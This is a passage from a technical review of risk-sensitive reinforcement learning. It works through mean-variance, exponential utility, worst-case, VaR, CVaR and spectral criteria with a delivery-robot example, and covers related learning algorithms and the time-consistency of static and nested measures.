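Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, offer a better defence of variance. They describe a factory process that deposits material on a surface. The manufacturer wants to deposit as much as possible but also wants the components to be alike, so an unusually thick layer is a fault too. Variance therefore measures something the manufacturer cares about.

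### Variance over many decisions

Variance causes more trouble when the agent makes several decisions. In one of Mannor and Tsitsiklis's examples, an agent can decline to play and receive nothing. If it plays, it receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability at the first step, then chooses a reward of 0 or 1 at the second. Suppose the variance of the total reward must be zero. An agent that remembers its first reward can choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so its total is always 1. An agent that sees only its current state cannot do this and has to decline.

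The first agent, however, gives up a reward after a lucky start to keep its total at 1. If it always took the 1 at the second step, its total would be 1 or 2, which is never worse. An agent that maximises mean minus λ times variance does the same when λ exceeds 2. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn more generally that a decision maker who has done unexpectedly well may then seek losses.

The usual methods for solving Markov decision processes rely on Bellman's principle of optimality, which states that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from the agent's current state. The principle fails here because an agent looking only at the second step has no reason to prefer 0 to 1.

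Mannor and Tsitsiklis also proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether some policy achieves at least a given mean with at most a given variance. So no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

The proof turns a puzzle about a list of whole numbers, such as 3, 5 and 8, into a decision process. Half the time, the run ends at once with a total of 0. Otherwise the agent passes through one state for each number and chooses whether to gain or lose that amount. The variance is zero only if these longer runs also total 0, so the agent has to split the numbers into two groups with equal sums, here 3 + 5 and 8. Nobody knows a fast way to do this for every long list of large numbers.

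García and Fernández cite this result as applying to mean minus variance, but the theorems concern a limit on variance. The same construction covers both. When λ is above 2, the best possible score is 0 if the numbers can be split evenly and negative if they cannot.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis partly get around the problem by adding the reward collected so far to the state. The mean of the total reward and the mean of its square are then linear functions of how often the agent takes each action in each state, so linear programming can approximate the best trade-off between mean and variance. However, this makes the state space much larger. With 100 states, 50 steps and whole-number rewards from −10 to 10, there are up to 100,100 combinations of state and running total. A computer can handle that many, but the method also requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not have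 at the start.

### Exponential utility

The exponential criterion, also called the entropic criterion, applies an exponential function to the whole return, takes the mean and converts the result back into units of reward:

maximise over π: −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βG)]

In this form, a positive β makes the agent risk-averse. As β approaches zero the score approaches the mean return, and as β grows the score approaches the lowest possible return. For route B at β = 0.05,

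E[exp(−βG)] = 0.95 × exp(−0.5) + 0.05 × exp(0.5) ≈ 0.5762 + 0.0824 = 0.6586

and the score is −ln(0.6586)/0.05, or about 8.35. Route B still beats the certain 8 of route A. At β = 0.1 its score falls to 7.23 and route A wins. The choice flips at a β of about 0.069.

For small β, the criterion is close to mean minus variance:

−(1/β) ln E[exp(−βG)] = E[G] − (β/2) Var(G) + terms of order β² and higher

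At β = 0.1, the first two terms give route B a score of 8.05, so it wrongly appears to still beat route A. The remaining terms matter because they reflect whether the unusual returns are good or bad. The next table shows the difference for all four routes.

| Route | Returns | Mean − 0.1 × variance | Exponential, β = 0.1 | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 10 (95%) or −10 (5%) | 7.1 | 7.23 | −10 |
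| C | 8 (95%) or 28 (5%) | 7.1 | 8.44 | 8 |
| D | 9.14 (99.9%) or −129 (0.1%) | 7.1 | −60 | −129 |

The exponential criterion correctly ranks route C above route A and gives route D a very poor score. García and Fernández write that methods of this kind also equate risk with variance, and so do not suit problems where a low-variance policy can carry a large risk. The table suggests that this criticism applies more to the small-β approximation than to the criterion itself.

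This sensitivity makes the score hard to estimate from a sample of trips. Route D's score depends almost entirely on a disaster that happens on one trip in 1,000, and about 37 percent of robots would complete 1,000 trips without it. Those robots would estimate the score at 9.14.

Exponential utility also handles sequences of decisions better than variance does. Because exp(−β(r₀ + r₁)) equals exp(−βr₀) × exp(−βr₁), the rewards already received multiply the utility of every remaining option by the same factor, so they don't affect the choice. The agent therefore doesn't have to track its running total, though it would with most other concave utility functions. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that a modified Bellman equation is enough to find the best policy.

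Discounting removes this convenience. It shrinks later rewards, so the agent becomes less risk-averse as the run goes on, and its best action can depend on the time as well as the state. García and Fernández count such time-dependent policies among the criterion's serious drawbacks. Another is that few algorithms could optimize it without a model of the environment, although Borkar derived a version of Q-learning for it in the early 2000s. One way to keep risk aversion from fading is to drop the discount factor, and Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, call risk-averse decision processes with undiscounted rewards a promising framework.

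### The sign of β

The sign of β that means risk-averse can differ between formulas, even within one paper, so readers comparing papers need to check it. García and Fernández first define a positive β as risk-averse, but their exponential formula, (1/β) ln E[exp(βG)], omits the minus signs, and they correctly state that it is risk-averse for negative β. Farhi (2025), in *R2L*, gives the version with minus signs, then one without them for long-run average rewards, and labels positive β risk-averse in both. The second label is reversed for rewards that the agent maximises. Without the minus signs, route B scores 9.56 at β = 0.1, above its mean of 9, so the formula favours the gamble.

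Part of the confusion probably comes from work that uses costs instead of rewards. An agent that minimises (1/β) ln E[exp(βC)], where C is its total cost, is risk-averse when β is positive. Anyone who replaces the cost with a reward also has to change the signs. Comparing the criterion's value for a gamble with the gamble's mean reward shows whether the signs are right, because a risk-averse criterion gives a value below the mean.

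### The worst return

The worst-case criterion, also called minimax, ranks policies by the lowest return each could produce. Route A scores 8 and route B scores −10. Route B would still score −10 if only one trip in a billion ended in a crash.

García and Fernández reproduce an example by Matthias Heger in which two policies have mean returns of 311 and 310, apart from a small shared term. Their worst returns are 44 and 310. The risk-neutral criterion picks the first policy because its mean return is one unit higher, while the worst-case criterion picks the second.

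Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, adapted a standard algorithm, Q-learning, to this criterion. Q-learning stores a number Q(s, a) for each state and action, which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions from then on. After each step, the agent forms a target from the reward it has just received and its best estimate for the next state, and moves the stored number part of the way towards that target:

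Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here η is a step size between 0 and 1. Good results push the estimate up and bad ones push it down, so it settles near the mean. Heger's version keeps the lowest target seen so far:

Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ max over a′ of Q̂(s′, a′) )

The maximum remains because the agent can choose its next action. The minimum deals with chance, which the agent cannot choose.

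Suppose the delivery robot starts with an estimate of 20 for both routes. The starting estimates have to be high because the rule can lower an estimate but never raise it. One trip on route A lowers its estimate to 8, where it stays. A successful first trip on route B lowers that route's estimate to 10, so the robot keeps choosing route B. The first crash lowers route B's estimate to −10, and no later success could raise it, so the robot takes route A from then on.

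The robot therefore becomes cautious only after it has crashed once, which happens on average on about its twentieth trip along route B. Even one crash is unacceptable if the robot can't be replaced. The rule also can't correct mistakes, so if a faulty sensor reports a crash that never happened, the robot will avoid the route forever.

Chris Gaskett tested Heger's algorithm in 2003 on a task in which an agent walks along a cliff and sometimes slips. According to García and Fernández, he found that the algorithm's extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. The agent learned to jump off the cliff at the start when it always took the action with the highest estimate.

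The criterion leads to this behaviour because, if the agent can slip at any point along the cliff, the worst outcome of every path is a fall. If a fall gives a reward of −100 and each step gives −1, with no discounting, then walking five steps and falling gives a total of −105, while jumping at once gives −100. The agent therefore jumps, however likely it is to reach the goal safely by walking.

Gaskett proposed a compromise that mixes the best and worst next actions, with a weight w between 0 and 1 (he called it β):

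Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ((1 − w) max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) + w min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)) − Q(s, a)]

With w = 0, this is ordinary Q-learning. At w = 0.5, the agent was about as pessimistic as Heger's, although it did reach the goal in some cases. García and Fernández describe w = 1 as the minimax algorithm, but it differs from Heger's rule because Gaskett takes the minimum over the agent's own next actions, not over the results of chance. Gaskett's rule suits a cliff, because the worst action at the edge is to step off, which has the same effect as a slip. It has no effect in the two-route problem, because the robot makes only one decision. The robot's estimate for route B therefore settles near 9 for every value of w, and it takes route B.

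Heger also suggested a milder criterion that ignores very bad returns if their probability is below a chosen level. At a level of 1 percent, route B still scores −10, but at 10 percent the crash is ignored and route B scores 10.

### Reweighting prediction errors

*Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Neuneier and Mihatsch, 1998) weights the agent's prediction errors instead of changing the return. The prediction error is the term in square brackets in the Q-learning rule. It is positive when a result is better than the agent expected and negative when it is worse. The method multiplies positive errors by 1 − κ and negative errors by 1 + κ, where κ lies between −1 and 1. At κ = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning. As κ approaches 1, the agent approaches worst-case behaviour, and negative values make it seek risk.

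The estimate for route B settles where the weighted pushes in each direction balance:

0.95 (1 − κ)(10 − Q) = 0.05 (1 + κ)(Q + 10), so Q = (9 − 10κ)/(1 − 0.9κ)

At κ = 0.5 this gives 7.27, and the robot takes route A. It would make the same choice if it maximised the mean return with a crash probability of 13.6 percent instead of 5 percent. The robot switches routes at a κ of about 0.36.

The method doesn't require transforming the reward or enlarging the state space. Neuneier and Mihatsch used it to compute investment strategies for an artificial stock market. It protects less against rare disasters than the exponential criterion does. At κ = 0.5, a bad result counts three times as much as normal relative to a good one, however severe it is. Route D therefore scores about 8.7, which is higher than route A's score, even though route D can return −129.

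García and Fernández add that estimates changed in this way no longer give the true long-term value of each action. The figure of 7.27, for example, does not predict what the robot will earn on route B, so an owner who wants a forecast has to calculate the mean separately.

A later paper, *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning*, applies a more general utility function to the prediction error. With suitable utility functions, its agents reproduce features of human choice, including different attitudes to gains and losses and a tendency to misjudge probabilities.

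### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Mean-variance methods are still used for the kind of problem that Markowitz studied. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) is motivated by portfolio selection over several periods and inventory management. According to the paper, there was still no efficient method for total rewards over a fixed number of steps, 14 years after Mannor and Tsitsiklis published their hardness result. The 2026 preprint on dynamic risk assessment recommends variance measures for financial portfolios. Finance also uses the Sharpe ratio, which divides mean return above a safe rate by its standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

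Exponential utility is better established in theory than in applied work, and at most two papers in the mapping study used it. Farhi lists it with mean-variance among the established criteria but uses neither for the routing problem in *R2L*, where the agent maximises the probability of arriving within a time budget. This objective suits a delivery with a strict deadline, because arriving very early has no extra value and the length of a delay does not matter.

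Robust methods, such as the one in *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (2024), take the worst case over plausible models rather than over chance outcomes. For route B, such an agent would assume the highest plausible crash probability but still average over crashes and safe arrivals.

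## Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR) are measures from finance that lie between the mean return and the worst case. Bank regulators have used both. The designer first chooses what fraction α of outcomes to count as bad, such as the worst 10 percent of trips. VaR is the highest return among those outcomes, and CVaR is their mean return.

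### The edge of the tail and the average inside it

Let F(z) be the probability that the return is z or less. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, define the two measures as

VaR_α(G) = the smallest z for which F(z) ≥ α

CVaR_α(G) = (1/α) × the integral of VaR_u(G) over u from 0 to α

On route B, F is 0.05 from −10 up to 10, where it jumps to 1. With α = 0.1, the VaR is 10, compared with 8 for route A. Route B is therefore better by this measure. Crashes don't affect its VaR because they happen on fewer than a tenth of trips, so the VaR would still be 10 if a crash returned −10,000.

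CVaR does take account of the crash. Half of the worst tenth of trips on route B are crashes and the other half are ordinary trips, so

CVaR = (0.05 × (−10) + 0.05 × 10) / 0.1 = 0

Route A's CVaR is 8, so it wins.

Many papers define CVaR as the mean of all returns at or below the VaR. Mead and colleagues limit this formula to continuous returns, and route B is an example of why. Its VaR is 10 and none of its returns are higher, so the formula gives the mean of all its returns, which is 9.

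Different definitions of VaR can also give different values. At α = 0.05, the formula above gives −10 for route B. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) defines VaR as the highest value that qualifies as the quantile, which is 10. The CVaR is −10 under both definitions.

Papers that use costs instead of rewards average the upper tail and often state the fraction they leave out, so the β = 0.9 that Enwerem and colleagues use corresponds to α = 0.1 here. Setting β = 0.5 averages the worst half of outcomes, so they are mistaken to call it risk-neutral. For route B, β = 0.5 gives 8, and only β = 0 gives the mean of 9.

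Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* that a quantile can change abruptly when the distribution changes slightly. If route B's crash probability rose from 9.9 to 10.1 percent, its VaR at α = 0.1 would fall from 10 to −10, while its CVaR would fall only from −9.8 to −10. VaR still suits some purposes, such as promising that nine in ten deliveries will arrive within an hour, if it doesn't matter how late the tenth is.

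### An optimisation formula

In 2000, Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula that gives CVaR without finding the quantile first:

CVaR_α(G) = max over y of { y − (1/α) × E[max(y − G, 0)] }

Here y is a target return and max(y − G, 0) is the amount by which a trip falls short of it. For route B at α = 0.1 and a target between −10 and 10, only crashes fall short, and the expression is

y − 10 × 0.05 × (y + 10) = 0.5y − 5

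The expression rises to 0 at y = 10. Above 10, every trip falls short of y, so the expression becomes 90 − 9y, which decreases as y increases. Its maximum value, 0, is the CVaR, and the y at which it occurs, 10, is the VaR.

The formula helps a learning agent because, once y is fixed, the agent only has to minimise an average shortfall, and reinforcement learning can already optimise averages. In a task with several steps, the agent generally also has to track the reward it has collected so far. The right y still has to be found.

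### Coherent risk measures

In 1999, Artzner and three colleagues proposed conditions that a sensible risk measure should meet, and called measures that meet them coherent. For a score ρ in which higher is better, the four usual conditions are:

- Monotonicity: if G₁ is at least as high as G₂ in every outcome, then ρ(G₁) ≥ ρ(G₂).
- Translation invariance: adding a certain amount c to the return adds c to the score.
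- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every return by a positive number k multiplies the score by k.
- Subadditivity: ρ(G₁ + G₂) ≥ ρ(G₁) + ρ(G₂). The name comes from the version for losses, where the inequality points the other way.

Mean minus variance fails the first condition, as its low score for route C showed. It also fails the third because it depends on the units of reward.

VaR fails the fourth, subadditivity, which requires that combining two activities not make them look riskier than they are separately. Suppose a company adds up the returns of independent robots on route B, with α = 0.1. For two robots, the chance of at least one crash is 9.75 percent, just under α, so the VaR of their total is 20. Adding a third robot, whose own VaR is 10, raises that chance to 14.3 percent. The VaR of the total then falls to 10 (two arrivals and one crash), but subadditivity requires at least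 20 + 10 = 30.

A manager who uses VaR to judge each robot separately sends all three along route B, because 10 is better than 8, but one who judges the three together sends them along route A, because 24 is better than 10.

CVaR is coherent. For the three robots on route B, it is about 8.5, above the sum of their separate scores, 0, but below route A's 24. For a thousand robots, it is roughly 8,750 on route B and 8,000 on route A, so ranking the routes by CVaR, as by the mean, puts a large fleet of cheap robots on route B.

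Coherence alone does not determine which risk measure to use. Positive homogeneity, for example, implies that a loss ten times as large is ten times as bad, which is doubtful if only the larger loss would bankrupt the owner.

### CVaR as a pessimistic mean

CVaR also equals the lowest mean that an opponent could produce by changing the probabilities of the outcomes within a limit:

CVaR_α(G) = min over w of E[w × G], with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1

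The weight w multiplies the probability of each outcome. With α = 0.1, the opponent can make an outcome at most ten times as likely. On route B, it would raise the crash probability from 5 to 50 percent, which would make the mean 0.

This version, called the dual form, gives α a practical meaning. With α = 0.1, the policy allows for bad outcomes being up to ten times as common as the model assumes. However, the opponent can only reweight outcomes that are in the model. If a robot estimates the probability of a crash on route B as zero because it has not yet seen one, the reweighted probability is also zero.

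### Weighting the whole distribution

CVaR depends only on returns in the lower tail. At α = 0.1, routes A and C both have a CVaR of 8, even though route C returns 28 on some trips.

Spectral risk measures avoid this by giving some weight to every part of the distribution:

SRM(G) = the integral of VaR_u(G) × φ(u) over u from 0 to 1

The function φ is never negative, has a total area of 1 and never increases as u grows, so a worse outcome never receives less weight than a better one. CVaR is the special case in which φ is 1/α up to α and zero afterwards. Moghimi and Ku (2025) explain in *Beyond CVaR* that any spectral measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. Because CVaR at α = 1 is the mean, a designer can average the mean and the CVaR at α = 0.1, which gives 8.5 for route C, 8 for route A and 4.5 for route B.

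*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) lists six choices of φ. One is the dual power spectrum, φ(u) = ν(1 − u)^(ν−1). When ν is a whole number, its score is the expected worst return in ν independent trips. For route B this is 8.05 with two trips and about 7.15 with three, so route A scores higher from three trips onwards. Another is the exponential spectrum, which weights outcomes by their rank, whereas exponential utility weights them by their size.

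Distortion risk measures apply a function g to the cumulative probabilities. Route B's score becomes 10 − 20 × g(0.05), as if the crash had probability g(0.05). When g is concave, the result is a spectral measure whose φ is the slope of g. VaR is also a distortion measure, but its g jumps from 0 to 1 at α, so it is not concave.

### Learning from the worst runs

A common way to train an agent for CVaR is a policy gradient method, which adjusts the policy's parameters, usually the weights of a neural network, to improve its score. The agent makes N runs with returns R₁ to R_N and finds their α-quantile, q. It then changes its parameters θ in the direction

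(1/(αN)) × the sum, over runs with Rᵢ ≤ q, of (Rᵢ − q) × ∇ log π_θ(actions in run i)

The last factor is the direction that makes the run's actions more likely. Since Rᵢ − q is zero or negative, the update makes the actions in bad runs less likely, and has the largest effect on those in the worst runs.

Mead and colleagues point out that at α = 0.05 the agent discards 95 percent of its experience. At α = 0.01, only 10 of every 1,000 runs are useful, so the agent would need 100,000 runs to get 1,000 useful ones.

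Better algorithms cannot entirely remove this need for more training runs. Wang and colleagues showed that in the hardest problems, an agent's total shortfall from the best possible CVaR over K training runs grows at least in proportion to √(SAK/α), where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, proves that an existing algorithm achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, even when returns take only a few distinct values, as on route B. At this rate, reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 requires ten times as many runs to reach the same average shortfall per run.

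The guarantee applies to small problems with known rewards. Other terms in Chen's bound dominate until K is about S²A²H⁴/α², where H is the number of steps. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and α = 0.01, that is 40 billion runs, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm may do much better in practice than the bound guarantees.

### Blindness to success

Training only on bad runs can also stop an agent from learning what makes a run succeed. Suppose an untrained robot gets lost on 90 of 100 runs, each with a return of −5, and happens to reach its goal on the other 10. With α = 0.05, every run in the tail has a return of −5. The quantile q is also −5, so Rᵢ − q is zero for all of them. Training discards the 10 runs that reached the goal, so the robot learns nothing.

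Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem "blindness to success". They observed it in a maze where as many as 90 percent of an agent's runs had the same low return. They also proved that the agent's chance of escaping it falls exponentially as the gap between the percentage of such runs and α grows.

One of their remedies is to start with the mean return as the objective and reduce α gradually. Mead and colleagues object that the agent may get stuck on the risk-neutral policy if that policy differs greatly from the cautious one. Another remedy is to sample difficult situations more often, but this requires control over the environment's randomness, which may be possible in a simulator but not on a real street. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues,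 2024) combines a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one so that every run contributes. According to Luo and Delage, this works mainly when a cautious agent and a risk-neutral agent should take the same action in most states.

Mead and colleagues keep every run but cap its return at a level C, so the agent maximises E[min(G, C)]. This is equivalent to setting y = C in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, and it gives the policy with the best CVaR if C equals that policy's VaR. In the two-route problem the right cap is 8, at which route A scores 8 and route B scores 7.1. With a cap of 10, route B scores higher than route A, at 9.

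The correct cap is unknown at the start, so the method moves C towards the VaR of the current policy. If the robot chooses between the two routes at random, its VaR at α = 0.1 is 8, which is the correct cap. If it has already settled on route B, its VaR is 10, and a cap of 10 keeps it on route B.

Mead and colleagues tested capping in a maze where the short path crosses a guarded zone. The guard is present 20 percent of the time and imposes a random penalty averaging 32, while reaching the goal earns 16 and each step costs 1. With α = 0.05 and six training runs per method, capping found the safe path all six times. A version of PPO that trained only on the worst episodes found it twice, took the guarded path once and failed to reach the goal three times. The basic policy gradient never reached the goal.

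They also used a betting game in which a player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80 percent chance of winning. Betting everything each time gives the highest mean profit, about 252 tokens, but loses all 16 tokens in 74 percent of games. At α = 0.2, the basic policy gradient learned to bet almost nothing, although a careful player can do better. Capping again scored higher. No single rule for setting the lowest permitted cap worked best in every task. In the mazes, a high minimum cap led the agent to the short path, which Mead and colleagues attribute to too little exploration.

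### Learning the quantiles of the return

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns for each action, not just the mean. One common version stores a set of quantiles. To learn the quantile at level u, the agent raises its estimate by ηu when a return is above it and lowers it by η(1 − u) when a return is below it, where η is a small step size. The estimate settles where a fraction u of returns lies below it.

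Suppose the robot stores 20 quantiles for route B, at levels 0.025, 0.075, 0.125 and so on. For an estimate between −10 and 10 at level 0.025, the average movement per trip is

0.95 × 0.025η − 0.05 × 0.975η = −0.025η

so the estimate sinks to −10. At level 0.075 the average movement is +0.025η, and the estimate rises to 10, as do all those above it. The average of the lowest two quantiles is 0, the CVaR at α = 0.1, and the average of all 20 is 9, the mean. In longer tasks, the agent uses the reward it has just received plus its discounted quantiles for the next state in place of the final return.

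Every run, including the successful ones, now improves some part of the estimate. But rare disasters remain hard to learn. Route D's disaster happens on one trip in 1,000, so the robot would need more than 500 evenly spaced quantiles to record it. With the 32 that Enwerem and colleagues used, route D would appear to give 9.14 on every trip. Applying CVaR to the learned distribution at every step also does not generally maximise the CVaR of the total return.

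Luo and Delage combine the policy gradient with a quantile method. Because CVaR is the average of the quantiles in the tail, they replace part of the CVaR objective with that average, which they learn with a quantile method that uses all the data. This doesn't change the value of the objective, and they report that the agent needs far fewer runs than with the policy gradient alone.

### Results against risk-neutral agents

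In *Beyond CVaR*, Moghimi and Ku compared their distributional algorithm with QR-DQN, a standard one that maximises the mean return. The simulated tasks included trading an asset whose price tends to return to its average and landing a spacecraft in wind. They trained their algorithm to maximise either the mean return, CVaR at α = 0.2, or an equal mix of the two.

| Agent and objective | Trading: mean | Trading: CVaR at 0.2 | Landing: mean | Landing: CVaR at 0.2 |
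|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, mean | 1.40 | −1.76 | 32.73 | −24.79 |
| New algorithm, mean | 1.43 | −1.36 | 27.36 | −8.07 |
| New algorithm, CVaR | 0.56 | −0.21 | 22.28 | −13.51 |
| New algorithm, equal mix | 1.11 | −0.68 | 31.70 | −2.85 |

In the trading results, the CVaR agent earned about 60 percent less on average than the same algorithm trained to maximize mean return, but it lost much less in the worst fifth of runs.

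The landing results are harder to interpret. The equal mix almost matched QR-DQN's mean and had a much better CVaR. But the new algorithm trained only for the mean also had a much better CVaR than QR-DQN, so most of the improvement may come from other features of the algorithm. The agent trained only for CVaR had a worse CVaR than the one trained only for the mean, and Moghimi and Ku suggest blindness to success as a likely reason. The standard deviation of CVaR across training runs ranged from about 15 to 23 points, so the 5-point gap between the equal mix and the mean-only version could easily be chance.

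Enwerem and colleagues trained a simulated robot with CVaR, and it reached 448 goals in 100 test episodes. It reached 329 when they replaced CVaR with expected violation cost, and 239 when they used no safety term. The average violation costs were 0.05, 0.06 and 0.05 respectively, so in these tests CVaR improved goal-reaching more than it reduced violations.

### Choosing α

Which route ranks best can depend on α. The last column of the next table gives the number of runs out of 1,000 that fall in the tail.

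| α | CVaR of route A | CVaR of route B | CVaR of route D | Runs in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 8 | 8.86 | 500 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 5 | 8.45 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 0 | 7.76 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 8 | −10 | 6.38 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 8 | −10 | −4.65 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 8 | −10 | −129 | 1 |

Route A has a higher CVaR than route B at any α below 0.5, but a higher CVaR than route D only when α is below about 0.12. At α = 0.1, route D's disastrous return of −129 lowers its CVaR to only slightly below 8, because the average includes 99 ordinary trips for every disaster. A smaller α gives the disaster more weight but leaves the agent with very few runs to learn from.

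Researchers seldom explain their choice of risk level, and levels such as 0.05 and 0.1 appear to be conventions. Mead and colleagues use 0.05 in two of their tasks and 0.2 in the other three, without giving a reason. Enwerem and colleagues describe β values of 0.9 and above as risk-averse and test 0.9 and 0.95, but they do not relate either value to an acceptable collision rate for their robot.

The dual form offers a better starting point for choosing α. If a designer thinks the true crash probability could be up to five times the estimate, α should be no higher than 0.2. The designer should also compare α with the probability of the worst event that matters, since an α many times larger will dilute that event's effect on the average. If the resulting α is too small for the available data, a limit on the probability of that event may work better than a tail average. When no single value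 is clearly right, the designer can report CVaR at several levels to show whether the ranking of policies depends on α. Moghimi and Ku do this in their actor-critic paper with a curve from 0.1 to 1.

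## Risk over a sequence of decisions

The two-route problem has one decision, so there is only one moment to measure its risk. A robot that makes 50 decisions could measure the risk of the whole run before it sets off, or measure the risk of the rest of the run at each step. Both approaches lead to the same choices if the robot maximises the mean return, but they can lead to opposite choices if it maximises CVaR.

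### Why a tail does not split into steps

A mean over a whole run is the average of the means after the first step:

E[G] = the sum over s′ of P(s′) × E[G | s′]

An agent can therefore work out the best action in each later state separately and combine the results. CVaR has no such rule. Suppose a run returns 100 with probability 0.9 and otherwise reaches a state Y, where the agent can choose either a certain return of 8 or a gamble that returns 0 or 20 with equal probability. With α = 0.1, the options compare as follows.

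| Measure | Sure 8 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR of the whole run, from the start | 8 | 10 |
| CVaR of what remains, at Y | 8 | 0 |
| Average of the CVaRs after the first step | 90.8 | 90 |

Measured from the start, the worst tenth of runs are exactly those that pass through Y. The CVaR is therefore the mean return at Y, which is higher for the gamble. An agent already at Y faces only the gamble's own outcomes, and the worst tenth of those all return 0. In the last row, averaging the later CVaRs gives the wrong value and the wrong choice.

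A criterion is time-consistent if a plan that is best at the start remains best in every state the agent later reaches. The mean return is time-consistent, but CVaR at a fixed α is not. An agent that plans to gamble but recalculates at Y will abandon its plan, which lowers its CVaR, measured from the start, from 10 to 8.

Both judgements at Y are defensible. An owner of many robots, who looks at the worst tenth of all runs, should want them to gamble at Y. An owner of a single robot may object that it has already missed the 90 percent chance of a good run and now faces only the coin toss. The designer has to decide which judgement the robot's policy should follow.

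### Static and nested measures

A static measure is applied once, to the total return. A nested measure is applied again at every step, working backwards from the end:

V(s) = max over a of CVaR_α[r + V(s′)]

Here V(s) is the value of state s, and the CVaR is taken over the possible next states s′. In the example, the nested measure gives Y a value of 8, because the sure payment is worth more than the gamble, whose value is 0. The start also has a value of 8. The agent never revises its plan, because it chose the action for each state by applying the measure from that state onward.

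This consistency comes with more caution. Suppose each of two independent steps loses 1 with probability 0.1, and α is 0.1 again. The total loss is 2 with probability 0.01 and 1 with probability 0.18, so the worst tenth of runs consists of all the double losses and some of the single ones:

static CVaR = (0.01 × 2 + 0.09 × 1) / 0.1 = a loss of 1.1

At each step considered separately, every outcome in the worst tenth is a loss of 1. The nested measure adds these losses over the two steps to get 2, the worst possible total, which occurs in one run in 100. With ten such steps, the static measure is about 2.85, while the nested measure is 10, a total loss that occurs in one run in ten billion.

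The gap arises because the dual form of CVaR at α = 0.1 lets an opponent make an outcome up to ten times as likely. The static measure applies this limit once to the whole run, while the nested measure applies it at every step. Over two steps, the opponent in the nested measure can therefore make the double loss 100 times as likely, raising its probability from 1 percent to 100 percent.

A designer can make the nested measure less conservative by raising α. In this example, an α of about 0.18 per step reproduces the static loss of 1.1 over two steps, but matching the static measure over ten steps takes about 0.35. The right α depends on the task's length and on how the losses arise, which the designer may not know.

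In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) prefer static measures because nested measures may not describe the lower tail of the total return, and the policies they produce tend to be harder to interpret and are often too cautious. An owner can check a static loss of 1.1 against a record of past runs by averaging the losses in the worst tenth. The nested loss of 2 can't be checked this way, because no tenth of the runs has an average loss that high.

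The nested measure is much easier to compute, because the agent only needs to know its current state. It also suits an owner who wants the robot to be cautious about what lies ahead, however well the run has gone so far. Without discounting, the static and nested versions of exponential utility are identical, so there is no need to choose between them. However, exponential utility lacks CVaR's simple interpretation as the average of the worst runs.

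### Adding a running total to the state

In 2011, Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed how an agent can maximise static CVaR and still plan one step at a time. Their method builds on Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, in which CVaR is the highest value of y − (1/α) × E[max(y − G, 0)] over all targets y. The agent is looking for the best policy and the best target, and it can search for two maxima in either order. For returns, the method works like this:

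1. Choose a starting target y.
2. Add to the state a number x, the part of the target that the agent has yet to collect. It starts at y, and after a reward r it becomes x − r, or (x − r)/γ with discounting.
3. Give no reward during the run, and at the end charge the agent for any shortfall, max(x, 0).
4. Find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end and picks the best action for every pair of s and x.
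5. Compare the starting targets and keep the one for which the formula gives the highest value.

In the example with state Y, the agent has collected nothing when it reaches Y, so x still equals y. For a target between 8 and 20, the sure payment falls short by y − 8 and the gamble by y/2 on average, so the gamble is better once the target exceeds 16. The formula gives 8 for targets from 8 to 16, rises to 10 at a target of 20, and stays at 10 up to a target of 100. The agent therefore picks a target of at least 20 and gambles at Y, which is the correct plan from the start. It has no reason to change its plan at Y, because it is still minimising the average shortfall from the same target.

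The extra number also changes what the agent does. Suppose the target is 20 and the agent has already collected 15 when it reaches Y. It needs only 5 more, so it should now take the sure 8, which leaves no shortfall, over the gamble, which leaves an average shortfall of 2.5.

The best policy can thus depend on past rewards, and an agent that sees only its current state may be unable to follow it. According to Muni and colleagues, most policy gradient methods for CVaR search only among policies that use the current state alone. They also cite Lim and Malik (2022), who found that the risk-sensitive distributional methods they examined optimise neither the static nor the nested measure.

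The main drawback of the running total is that it can take any value, and its range grows with the length of the run and the scale of the rewards. Many researchers therefore considered the method impractical and looked for a quantity with a smaller range to track.

### Tracking the risk level instead

In 2015, Yinlam Chow and three colleagues proposed tracking the risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. They started from a correct formula for the CVaR of a fixed policy:

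CVaR_α(G) = min over w of the sum over s′ of P(s′) × w(s′) × CVaR_{α·w(s′)}(G | s′)

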